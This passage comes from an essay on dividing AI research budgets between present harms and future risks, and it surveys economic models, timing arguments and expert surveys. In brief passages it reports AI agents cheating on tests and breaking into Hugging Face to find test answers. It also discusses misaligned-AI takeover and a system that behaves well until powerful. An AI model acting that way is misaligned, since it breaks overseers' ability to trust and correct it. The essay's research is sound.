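Small errors in the division waste little money. A funder who gives future risks 10% of the budget when they deserve 25% wastes less than a tenth of it, but the waste grows quickly as the gap widens. The weights therefore don't need to be exact, though it matters a great deal whether future risks deserve more or less weight than present harms.

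The best division also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If benefits grow with the square root of effort, returns diminish more slowly than if they are logarithmic, and it makes sense to concentrate more on the more effective kind of work. If future-risk work is a third as effective, its best share is then 10% instead of 25%. Two people could therefore agree about how effective each kind of work is and still disagree about whether a 90–10 split needs to change. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic assumption is "doing quite a bit of work" in his own models.

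Returns can also increase at first. One person with no computing budget may learn almost nothing about how to control an advanced AI agent, while a team of ten with a good laboratory learns a lot. A funder with little money might do better to build one strong team than to divide the money in the proportions above.

### Probability, size and date

The weight for a future risk is the product of how likely the risk is, how much damage it would do, and how far research can reduce it. Halving the probability therefore halves the weight. If the future risk and present harms started with equal weights, the best share of effort for the future risk would fall from 50% to 33%. Cutting the probability to a tenth of its original value would reduce that share to 9%. Changing the amount of damage by the same proportion has the same effect. A 10% chance of a million deaths gets the same weight as a 1% chance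 of ten million, if research can reduce both by the same proportion.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) shows how such inputs affect a different division, between spending to reduce AI's existential risk and ordinary consumption. He starts with a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction, with the danger coming after ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that a whole year's national income would buy half of that reduction. He values a life at $10 million, about what American government agencies use to judge safety rules, and gives no value to future generations. The table shows the best spending in each year before the danger arrives.

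| Assumption | Best annual spending, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Modest value for future generations | 29.5% |

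Doubling the risk raises the optimal amount of spending by only about half, because the extra money achieves less. A later date lowers annual spending but raises the total. Spending 10.2% of income a year for 20 years adds up to about two years' income, while spending 16.9% a year for five years adds up to less than one.

Sometimes the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is nothing. If the risk is 0.1% and the other starting assumptions stay the same, even the first dollar does more good as ordinary consumption. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, and spending nothing was best in 33% of them, mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

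These percentages aren't research budgets. In the United States, 15.8% of national income is trillions of dollars a year, and no one knows what that would buy. Jones assumes a figure for how effective the spending would be, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a much lower one. His results are more useful for showing that effectiveness matters as much as the probability of disaster, although surveys cover the probability far more often.

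### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually estimate marginal value by multiplying three factors. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar or person would increase that effort.

Suppose that ending discrimination by hiring tools would be worth 100 points, and that funders spend $50 million a year on it. Suppose also that preventing a certain kind of loss of control would be worth 1,000 points, after allowing for the chance that it never happens, and that funders spend $10 million a year on that. Finally, suppose that a 1% increase in effort on each would solve 0.1% of the hiring problem and 0.02% of the control problem.

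An extra $1 million raises spending on hiring tools by 2%, which solves 0.2% of the problem and is worth 0.2 points. The same money raises spending on control by 10%. That also solves 0.2% of the problem, but it is worth 2 points, ten times as much. If control were ten times harder to make progress on, the extra $1 million would be worth the same in either area, even though hiring tools get five times as much money.

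In the logarithmic formula, importance and tractability together make up the weight *a*, and neglectedness is 1/*x*. Tractability is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains how the career-advice nonprofit replaced a qualitative score with an estimate of how much of a problem doubling the resources would solve. Doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage from an easy problem, but only about 1% from a hard one. Someone who has never worked on a problem will struggle to tell which figure applies.

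Neglect alone doesn't show where effort should go. People may neglect a problem because it is trivial, already solved, or impossible to make progress on. Few scientists work on perpetual motion, for example, but adding another would achieve nothing. The logarithmic formula also fails for a problem that nobody works on, because it gives the first unit of effort infinite value. *Against neglectedness* criticises 80,000 Hours for giving neglectedness too much weight with little justification.

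Neglect is also easy to measure badly. Future risks look neglected if one counts conference papers, but well funded if one looks at philanthropy. The most relevant measure would cover all kinds of effort on the particular problem, including what others will probably do before anyone needs the solution. If companies are about to spend heavily on making AI agents more reliable because customers demand it, a charity that sees little research on the topic today could be wrong to call it neglected.

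### When to do the work

Delaying work on a present harm lets the harm continue. A biased hiring tool turns away more people every year it stays in use, so fixing it two years sooner spares two years' worth of applicants. A defence against a future risk only has to be ready in time, but when the work is done still matters. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, explains why working on such a defence early can be better or worse than working on it late.

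The reason to wait is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, which Ord calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that companies built another kind, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's writing is an example of work that became outdated.

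Ord gives four reasons to start early:

- **Course setting:** a field that is heading the wrong way gains more from a correction the sooner it comes.
- **Self-improvement:** people and organisations have longer to use skills that they acquire early.
- **Growth:** an hour spent on bringing people into a field could lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** some research has to happen in stages, and extra people can't do the last stage before the first.

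He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. These numbers were guesses and depended on how much time was left. He cited a survey of experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. He also allowed that some early technical research is useful because it can show whether a risk is real and give a new field academic credibility.

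Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added that nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If advanced AI comes soon, only people already working on the problem can help, so each of them matters more than if it comes late, when many others will have had time to prepare. He compared scenarios in which roughly human-level AI comes within 20 years with those in which it takes 20 to 70, and collected estimates from colleagues at the institute.

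His first model counts only the direct value of the work and multiplies three ratios. By the median estimates, the early scenarios were 0.22 times as likely as the late ones. Research done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenarios as to the late ones, because the early ones' details are easier to foresee. The late scenarios would eventually receive ten times as much work, which makes each unit of work on the early ones ten times as valuable. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3.3, so work on the early scenarios comes out about three times as valuable as work on the late ones.

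The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% boost to a field today leaves it 1% larger from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on the late scenarios, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Late scenarios now come out ahead by about half.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates also varied so much that swapping one colleague's numbers for another's could reverse the result. With the lowest estimate of future work (1.4 times as much on late scenarios, instead of ten), even the first model favours late scenarios. The 0.22 also looks too low now, because it dates from when nearly everyone thought AI would come late. If early and late scenarios were equally likely, the first model would favour early ones by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1,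 though the other estimates are just as old.

Ord returned to the subject in 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects that specialists in AI risk already do so heavily and may neglect slower projects. He puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five, so a book or a new research field that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. He also points out that direct work on safety is worth more now, when fewer people are doing it.

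None of these timing models compares future risks with present harms, but they do suggest that keeping the same share every year would be a mistake. A funder might reasonably spend more on training people while a danger seems distant, and more on specific defences as its form becomes clear.

### Computing power at a single company

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) applies the same marginal reasoning to a more detailed problem. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one AI company during the 18 months in which its systems go from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. A regulator wants to make a catastrophe less likely, but can reduce the value customers get over that period by at most 11.5% and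 delay progress by at most a year.

The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. Gan takes its 75% probability from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says his results follow from that group's judgements and are not his own estimates. He assumes that half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, for example because the company can study models already in use. He assumes the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of computing power, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning overall by about a fifth.

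Safety knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The starting probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

Raising safety research to a steady 14.8%, with all the extra computing power coming from customers, cuts the probability of catastrophe to 58%. Giving up the same amount of customer value, but mostly at the beginning, cuts it to 51%. On this plan, safety research starts with more than a third of the computing power and drops to 5% by the time capabilities are halfway to the end point. *H* falls to about 0.71, roughly half its starting value. If Gan starts from a 25% probability instead, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

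Early safety work does well in this model because it protects against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less while the models are weaker and the company has fewer computers. But the main version assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date. This leaves out the problem Ord called nearsightedness, which is that early researchers may prepare for the wrong kind of system, so the result can't show that early research is better when that problem exists. The model also covers only 18 months, while Ord was writing about decades.

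Gan mainly asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. The answer depends partly on how much of the power that capability research frees at the end can go to customers, and partly on the existing split. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that the extra power should come from capability research.

Gan's model is related to the division between present harms and future risks but doesn't settle it, because the model leaves out present harms. It counts serving customers purely as a benefit, even if one of them uses the service to screen job applicants unfairly. A regulator could follow Gan's best plan exactly and still not know whether the next researcher should audit a hiring tool or test a method of controlling AI.

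### Comparing unlike harms

Critics of these calculations can question how they weigh different harms, since there is no obvious unit for adding up a refused loan, a leaked medical record and the end of humanity. Cotton-Barratt avoided the problem by comparing only different kinds of work on existential risk, because he had no good sense of how to trade such work off against ordinary goods. Jones's figure of $10 million per life can be used to compare deaths and, with some effort, injuries and lost income, but it is little help in measuring the humiliation of being refused a loan because of one's race.

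A defender can reply that people who divide a budget make this comparison anyway. Under logarithmic returns, spending 90% on present harms and 10% on future risks is best only if present harms deserve nine times the weight. Someone who supports that split can decide whether they believe that figure.

Rough agreement can also be enough. If some advisers give future risks a third of the weight of present harms and others give future risks three times the weight, the shares they favour for future risks range from 25% to 75%, so they would all want to raise a share of 10%. This reply fails when the disagreement is much wider, for instance when one adviser thinks loss of control is a fantasy and another thinks it is the likely outcome.

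### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between these wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all future human lives, as The New York Review of Books recounts. If that future could hold a trillion lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 1,000 lives on average. Larger guesses about the future population raise that number without limit, so a budget divided by this calculation would soon give almost nothing to research on present harms.

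Nobody could detect a change of one in a billion, so a project's claim to achieve it can't be checked, which is a good reason to distrust any argument that depends on such numbers. But the case for work on future risks doesn't have to use them. Jones uses a risk of 1% and counts only people already alive. Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) presents a simple model in which reducing existential risk is worth a lot but not overwhelmingly more than everything else. A funder can also ignore probabilities below some stated level, although any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary.

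Doubts about larger probabilities should be included in the calculation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that challenges to the main arguments for existential risk from AI affect how much priority AI's immediate harms should get relative to its distant ones, and how much AI should get relative to causes such as poverty and climate change. Someone who finds those challenges convincing can use a lower probability and recalculate the share.

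### Justice to people harmed now

People who think present victims have a stronger moral claim may reject the whole calculation. If software has wrongly cut off a family's benefits, the family's claim to a remedy is just as strong even if a laboratory could do more good with the money.

A funder can respect this by setting a minimum for present harms and applying the marginal rule only to the rest. Suppose the calculation gives future risks 75% but the funder reserves 40% for present harms. Future risks then get 60%, and by the measure used in the first table, the minimum costs about 5% of the budget. If the calculation had given future risks 25%, the minimum would have made no difference.

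The best division also depends on who is responsible for repairing the harm. The company or agency that caused it should normally pay for the repair from its own budget. A charity that funds research didn't cause the harm and has more freedom to spend its money where it helps most. A regulator has less freedom because people rely on it for protection.

This reply won't satisfy people who think that present victims have an absolute claim. The calculation can't show how large the minimum should be, and they would set it at 100% for as long as any present victim needs help, whatever the harm to future victims.

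### Researchers can't all switch

The worked example assumes that effort can move freely between topics, but a sociologist who has spent ten years studying welfare offices can't become an expert on the internals of language models by next year. Even 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems*, includes personal fit as a fourth factor in its career advice.

The rule still works if each person applies it to their own options. Suppose one more unit of typical work does three times as much good on future risks as on present harms. A researcher on present harms should then switch only if they would be more than a third as productive working on future risks. The sociologist probably wouldn't be, and should stay. Someone who tests image classifiers for bias might keep most of their productivity if they switched to testing models for dangerous abilities, and a student who hasn't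 chosen a field gives up very little. A change in the division should therefore come mostly from new people and those with transferable skills.

Money and people can also have different best uses within the same field. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that experienced researchers who want to prevent an AI takeover and can start immediately should probably concentrate on scenarios where AI automates its own research by about 2027. Funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because turning large sums into trained researchers and working organisations takes years. The conclusion rests on rough personal guesses that the note says could easily have come out differently on another day, so the distinction between money and people is more convincing than the dates.

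### Nobody controls the whole budget

With so many separate decision-makers, no one can impose a calculated division. But a single funder can take everyone else's effort as given and put the next dollar where it does the most good. If enough others do the same, the overall division should move towards the best one.

When one foundation adds money to a topic, other funders may withdraw some of theirs. If it adds $10 million and they withdraw $6 million, the topic gains only $4 million. Many people may also respond to the same gap at once and put more into it than it needs. Up-to-date public records of grants and hiring plans would help with both problems.

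Separate decisions can also go badly when each organisation bears only part of the harm it causes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, models three competing AI companies and finds a 75% probability of catastrophe if they race and 5.8% if they all follow a common rule. With a less dangerous technology, the figures are 25% and 3.8%. These companies are choosing how fast to advance, and researchers who choose different topics don't endanger each other in the same way. But the companies also decide how much safety research to do, and one that slows down to do more of it bears the whole burden while its rivals share the benefit. A rule that binds all the companies might remove that problem, but better advice to each one wouldn't.

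## What divisions have researchers and funders proposed?

Few people who argue about the division have proposed what share of effort each side should get. Most say which kind of work should come first, or look for work that both sides could support. The best-known figure, a third of AI research budgets, covers safety and ethics together.

### Present harms first

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude their survey of AI researchers by recommending that researchers and policymakers work together on "sociotechnical" risks that already worry the public, instead of speculating about future risks. Sociotechnical risks come from how people and institutions use a technology as well as from the technology itself. One of their reasons is that researchers and the public largely agree. Given a list of possible negative impacts, the surveyed researchers had the same top three as the British public in a 2023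 survey by the Office for National Statistics: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also distrust the powerful voices that dominate the debate, since people with a political or financial stake in a technology may not assess it fairly.

This agreement doesn't show that research on those three problems would do the most good, because the marginal rule depends on how far research could reduce each problem, which the survey didn't measure. Public concern also tends to come after harm. Few people worried about emotional dependence on chatbots in 2021, so a programme limited to risks "already of clear public concern" would have left it out.

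In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but gradually, because organisations take years or decades to adopt a new technology. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so society has many chances to shape them even if the models improve quickly.

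They call catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that more research could settle the question. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because no measurement can reveal how politics will unfold.

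Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the catastrophe mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that its owners would notice the fault long before giving it that much power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. On this view, the more important risks come from people using AI for their own ends, and include entrenched discrimination, mass job losses, surveillance and concentration of power.

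Several of those risks lie mostly in the future, so this isn't simply a case for studying present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for questions that safety research has neglected, such as how criminals actually use AI, but they don't ask funders to cut other research. They call compromise "healthy" in research funding, though they think it is unlikely to work in policy, because a measure against one danger can make another worse. Restricting open models, for example, might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate the market.

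For policy, they recommend resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage from unpredictable events. One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they trust email filters and browser warnings more than training the model to refuse.

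Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. Three should help however AI develops. They include protecting the free press, funding research on AI risks, and building early-warning systems. The fourth group, which includes open model releases and a wider range of regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would still pursue it, but cautiously and while preparing to change course.

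The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the line between speculative risks and others. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of one before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Nobody has a precise model of whether AI will erode social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat that as a serious risk.

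The group adds that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist. In early March 2020, some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China as within it.

The point about social trust is hard to answer because it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor demand better evidence for catastrophe than for the harms they expect. COVID-19 is weaker support, since it is one case in which the people who worried were right, and the group itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing.

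Recent experience also casts some doubt on the idea that organisations won't adopt faulty systems. Companies sell models that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's test runs, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for test answers. But none of these systems had the power to do irreversible damage. It is still unknown whether their owners would fix such faults before giving them that much power.

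### Future risks first

*Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for technical safety research from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), makes a moderate case for this position. The funder expected steady progress alone to set a new record for AI capability in 2025, perhaps several times. Many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. Open Philanthropy concluded that it was worth planning immediately for the possibility of AI that transforms the world, including the risk that such systems would be misaligned.

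This argument can apply even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as the risk is high enough to justify preparing for it. A person could accept it and still want a large budget for present harms.

*My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* goes much further, arguing that unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe unless the theory of alignment improves a great deal. The grantmaker expects superintelligence to be unaligned by default, as developers move from training AI mostly to imitate human text to training it by trial and error, with learning that continues during use. The strategy is therefore to fund only work that might delay or avert this outcome, especially work that makes an aligned superintelligence more likely to come first. Technical projects must be ambitious enough that they might apply even to systems far more intelligent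 than people.

Someone with beliefs that strong who followed the marginal rule would give nearly all new money to future risks, provided that research could reduce them. But such confidence is hard to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can base a probability on similar past events, as car insurers do, or on a precise model, as poker players do. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The grantmaker's test for technical projects is also hard to apply, because nobody has a superintelligence to try a method on, so a funder will get little feedback about which projects were any good.

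Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that defences against superintelligence could themselves do harm, for example if licences left powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. The AI Futures Project replies that most real proposals would regulate those companies or bind governments by treaty, which would also reduce the concentration of power. This reply is more convincing for a treaty to slow development than for a licence that only a rich company could afford.

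A narrow strategy is also easier to defend for one donor than for a whole field. A small funder can leave audits of hiring tools to others if they are paying for them.

### A larger total

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked for more work on both present harms and future risks in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

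Competition is a large part of their reasoning. They argue that without progress on safety, a developer must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who will take that risk. They admit that technical work may not solve the main problems in time, so they also want research that would help governments act and limit the damage if safety measures fail. This includes ways to assess whether a system is inclined to use its dangerous abilities, and defences against influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks.

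The proposal does not specify how to divide the money between safety and ethics. A company with a $3 billion research budget would have to set aside $1 billion for the two together. It could meet the target by spending $900 million of that on controlling future systems, or $900 million on discrimination and privacy. People in both communities can therefore support the proposal even if each group hopes to get most of the money.

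No major AI company appears to have adopted the target. OpenAI had made a narrower promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that share.

AI companies don't usually publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders have to use rough substitutes. In Gan's model of an AI company, safety starts with about 9% of the computing power used for research. Computing is a reasonable substitute for spending because it accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that Gan cites. If his starting figures are realistic, such a company would have to more than triple safety's share to reach a third.

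Published papers suggest a higher share. Safety and reliability made up roughly a sixth of the companies' generative AI papers in the data that Strauss and colleagues collected. That probably overstates their share of spending, because companies have more reason to keep capability research secret.

The biggest problem with a fixed share is that companies would decide what counts towards it. A company could get much closer to a third by relabelling product development, such as work to make its AI agents more reliable. Funders or regulators would need a definition that excluded such work or counted only part of it. The competition that Bengio and Hinton describe would also discourage companies from meeting a voluntary target, since the first to move a third of its budget might fall behind.

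### Closer study of deployed systems

Strauss and colleagues want more research on what AI systems do once people are using them. Laboratory tests miss much of this, because a model's behaviour depends on the prompt, the surrounding software and how people use it over time. A product that another business builds on a model may also lack the safeguards in the developer's chatbot. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well such businesses add safeguards of their own.

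AI companies hold most of the evidence, including conversation logs, incident reports and internal test results. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers structured access to such data. They think this will probably require legal protections, because disclosure could expose a company to lawsuits. Drug makers, car makers and airlines already face independent testing and compulsory disclosure.

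Access to many conversations matters most for rare problems. Suppose a chatbot encourages a delusion in one conversation in ten million. A researcher with 100,000 donated conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing a single case. A service with 300 million conversations a day would have about 30 cases daily.

Records of use could also provide evidence about future risks by showing how often working agents cheat, hide mistakes or exceed their instructions, and whether this becomes more common as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence about misuse. They note that the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports and so depends on what journalists choose to cover. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they also describe a plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system that would show when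 agents had become capable enough to transform work in a particular field.

However, a system that behaves well only until it gains more power would have no record of misbehavior before then. The AI Futures Project also expects AI companies themselves to be among the most important users of advanced AI, because they can use it to speed up their own research. Researchers with access only to public products would learn nothing about that use. Privacy is another difficulty, because people tell chatbots things they might not tell anyone else.

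### Shared measures without shared reasons

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two communities could cooperate on some policies without settling their disagreement. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law, in which people accept the same decision for different reasons. Two judges can agree that a search was illegal, for example, without sharing a theory of the constitution. Similarly, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about loss of control might both want companies to report serious incidents. Stix and Maas thought that people may have exaggerated the differences between the communities, but that cooperation made sense even if the differences were real.

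Something close to a test of this idea came in November 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had co-written *AI 2027*. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

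Their long-term views differ greatly. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

All five nevertheless agreed that alignment is unsolved and that research on it deserves investment, for example in interpretability, scalable oversight and monitoring of models' written reasoning. They also agreed that developers need controls that would work even if alignment failed, that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the most advanced models.

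So two critics of superintelligence forecasts endorsed much of the technical research that people who fear superintelligence want. This suggests the approach can guide research as well as policy. But none of the statement's eleven points is about discrimination or privacy, so it is a much better guide to where the two camps agree on advanced AI than to where AI ethics and AI safety agree.

Agreements of this kind also tend to leave out the hardest choices, where people's reasons matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can do much to manage AI. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If a funder had to choose between a theoretical alignment project and better defences against phishing, the two sides would probably give opposite advice. The AI Futures Project calls its opponents "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", and disagreements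 about budgets probably fall mostly in the 25%.

### What specialists choose when asked

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, the organisers asked attendees where their community should direct more or fewer resources. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

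They rated each area from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more effort). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. The negative score came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more effort.

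Another question let respondents choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. The top group consisted of advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. By McAleese's count, technical research already employs more people than the rest of AI safety, so many respondents may consider it vital but less neglected.

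One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, recommended memos that promoted work on human takeover, and then polled the attendees. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk. The organisers' side replied that many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading most of the memos, and that attendees' votes soon determined which memos got priority.

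The same critic thought the question was confusing, because it asked what the community should do "on the current margin". Someone who imagined a growing budget could answer "more" for everything, but with a fixed budget, more for one area meant less for another. A score of −0.14 could therefore reflect doubts about work on misalignment or different readings of the question. The survey also covered only the resources of people who work on existential risk, so it can't show how they would divide a budget that included present harms.

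Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists for MIT FutureTech about both present AI harms and future AI risks. The specialists came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over repeated rounds. This makes them less likely to defer to well-known colleagues and can clear up disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions.

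Panellists estimated how likely each of five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), was by late 2030 for each risk in their own area. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, and again assuming that they made reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity under the first assumption.

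| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with reasonable efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The average severities are so close that the order means little. The list also mixes present harms, such as false information, with future risks, such as a mass attack with an AI-designed weapon.

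The last column may not show where effort would achieve most. With reasonable efforts, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe AI, fell by more than half. For concentration of power, it fell by about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues described those efforts only briefly, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies, and research might have been only a small part of them.

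Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because it was near enough for grounded judgements but long enough to include emerging risks. That horizon excludes any catastrophe after 2030, which is when many people who fear loss of control expect it to happen. The scale also counts a disaster that killed a million people and one that killed everyone as equally catastrophic, so the ranking can't reflect the special importance that some people give to extinction.

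The panel's personal worries didn't always match its severity ratings. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on AI, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when panel members could choose three top concerns from the full list.

The ranking also leaves out much of what a research funder needs to know. Saeri and colleagues cite the risk-management standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Unlike the marginal rule, that approach doesn't account for how much work others are already doing or whether more would help. The conclusions on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, are about stronger safeguards, enforceable rules and international coordination, and don't include a division of research.

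### The next 100 researchers

The table shows how a funder who fully adopted each position might divide 100 additional researchers. The second column lists what the position's supporters ask for. The numbers are inferences from the supporters' reasons, since none of them has proposed such a split. "Both" means projects that would help with both present harms and future risks.

| Position | What supporters ask for | Present harms (inferred) | Future risks (inferred) | Both (inferred) |
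|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms first | Work on risks that already concern the public | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Resilience | More study of how people use and misuse AI, and defences that help whatever happens | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Future risks first, in its strictest form | Only projects that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A larger total | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethics | Open | Open | Open |
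| Study of deployed systems | Outside access to data on AI products in use | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Shared measures | Work that people support for different reasons | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The two rows that put all 100 researchers on one side closely follow what O'Donovan et al. and the grantmaker wrote. The figures for resilience and deployed systems are much rougher, and another reader of the same arguments could easily put 20 researchers in a different column.

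Under the one-third proposal, a company far below the target would have to assign every new researcher to safety or ethics. If 9% of its 1,000 researchers already did such work, hiring 100 more and assigning them all to it would raise the share to only about 17%.

Supporters of different positions would hire some of the same researchers. Those who favor resilience, research on deployed systems or shared measures would all want someone who studies how often working AI agents cheat. The grantmaker would probably first want to know whether the findings could apply to a superintelligence. An auditor of welfare software would be an obvious choice for O'Donovan and colleagues, but the grantmaker would be more interested in a mathematician working on how to align a superintelligence.
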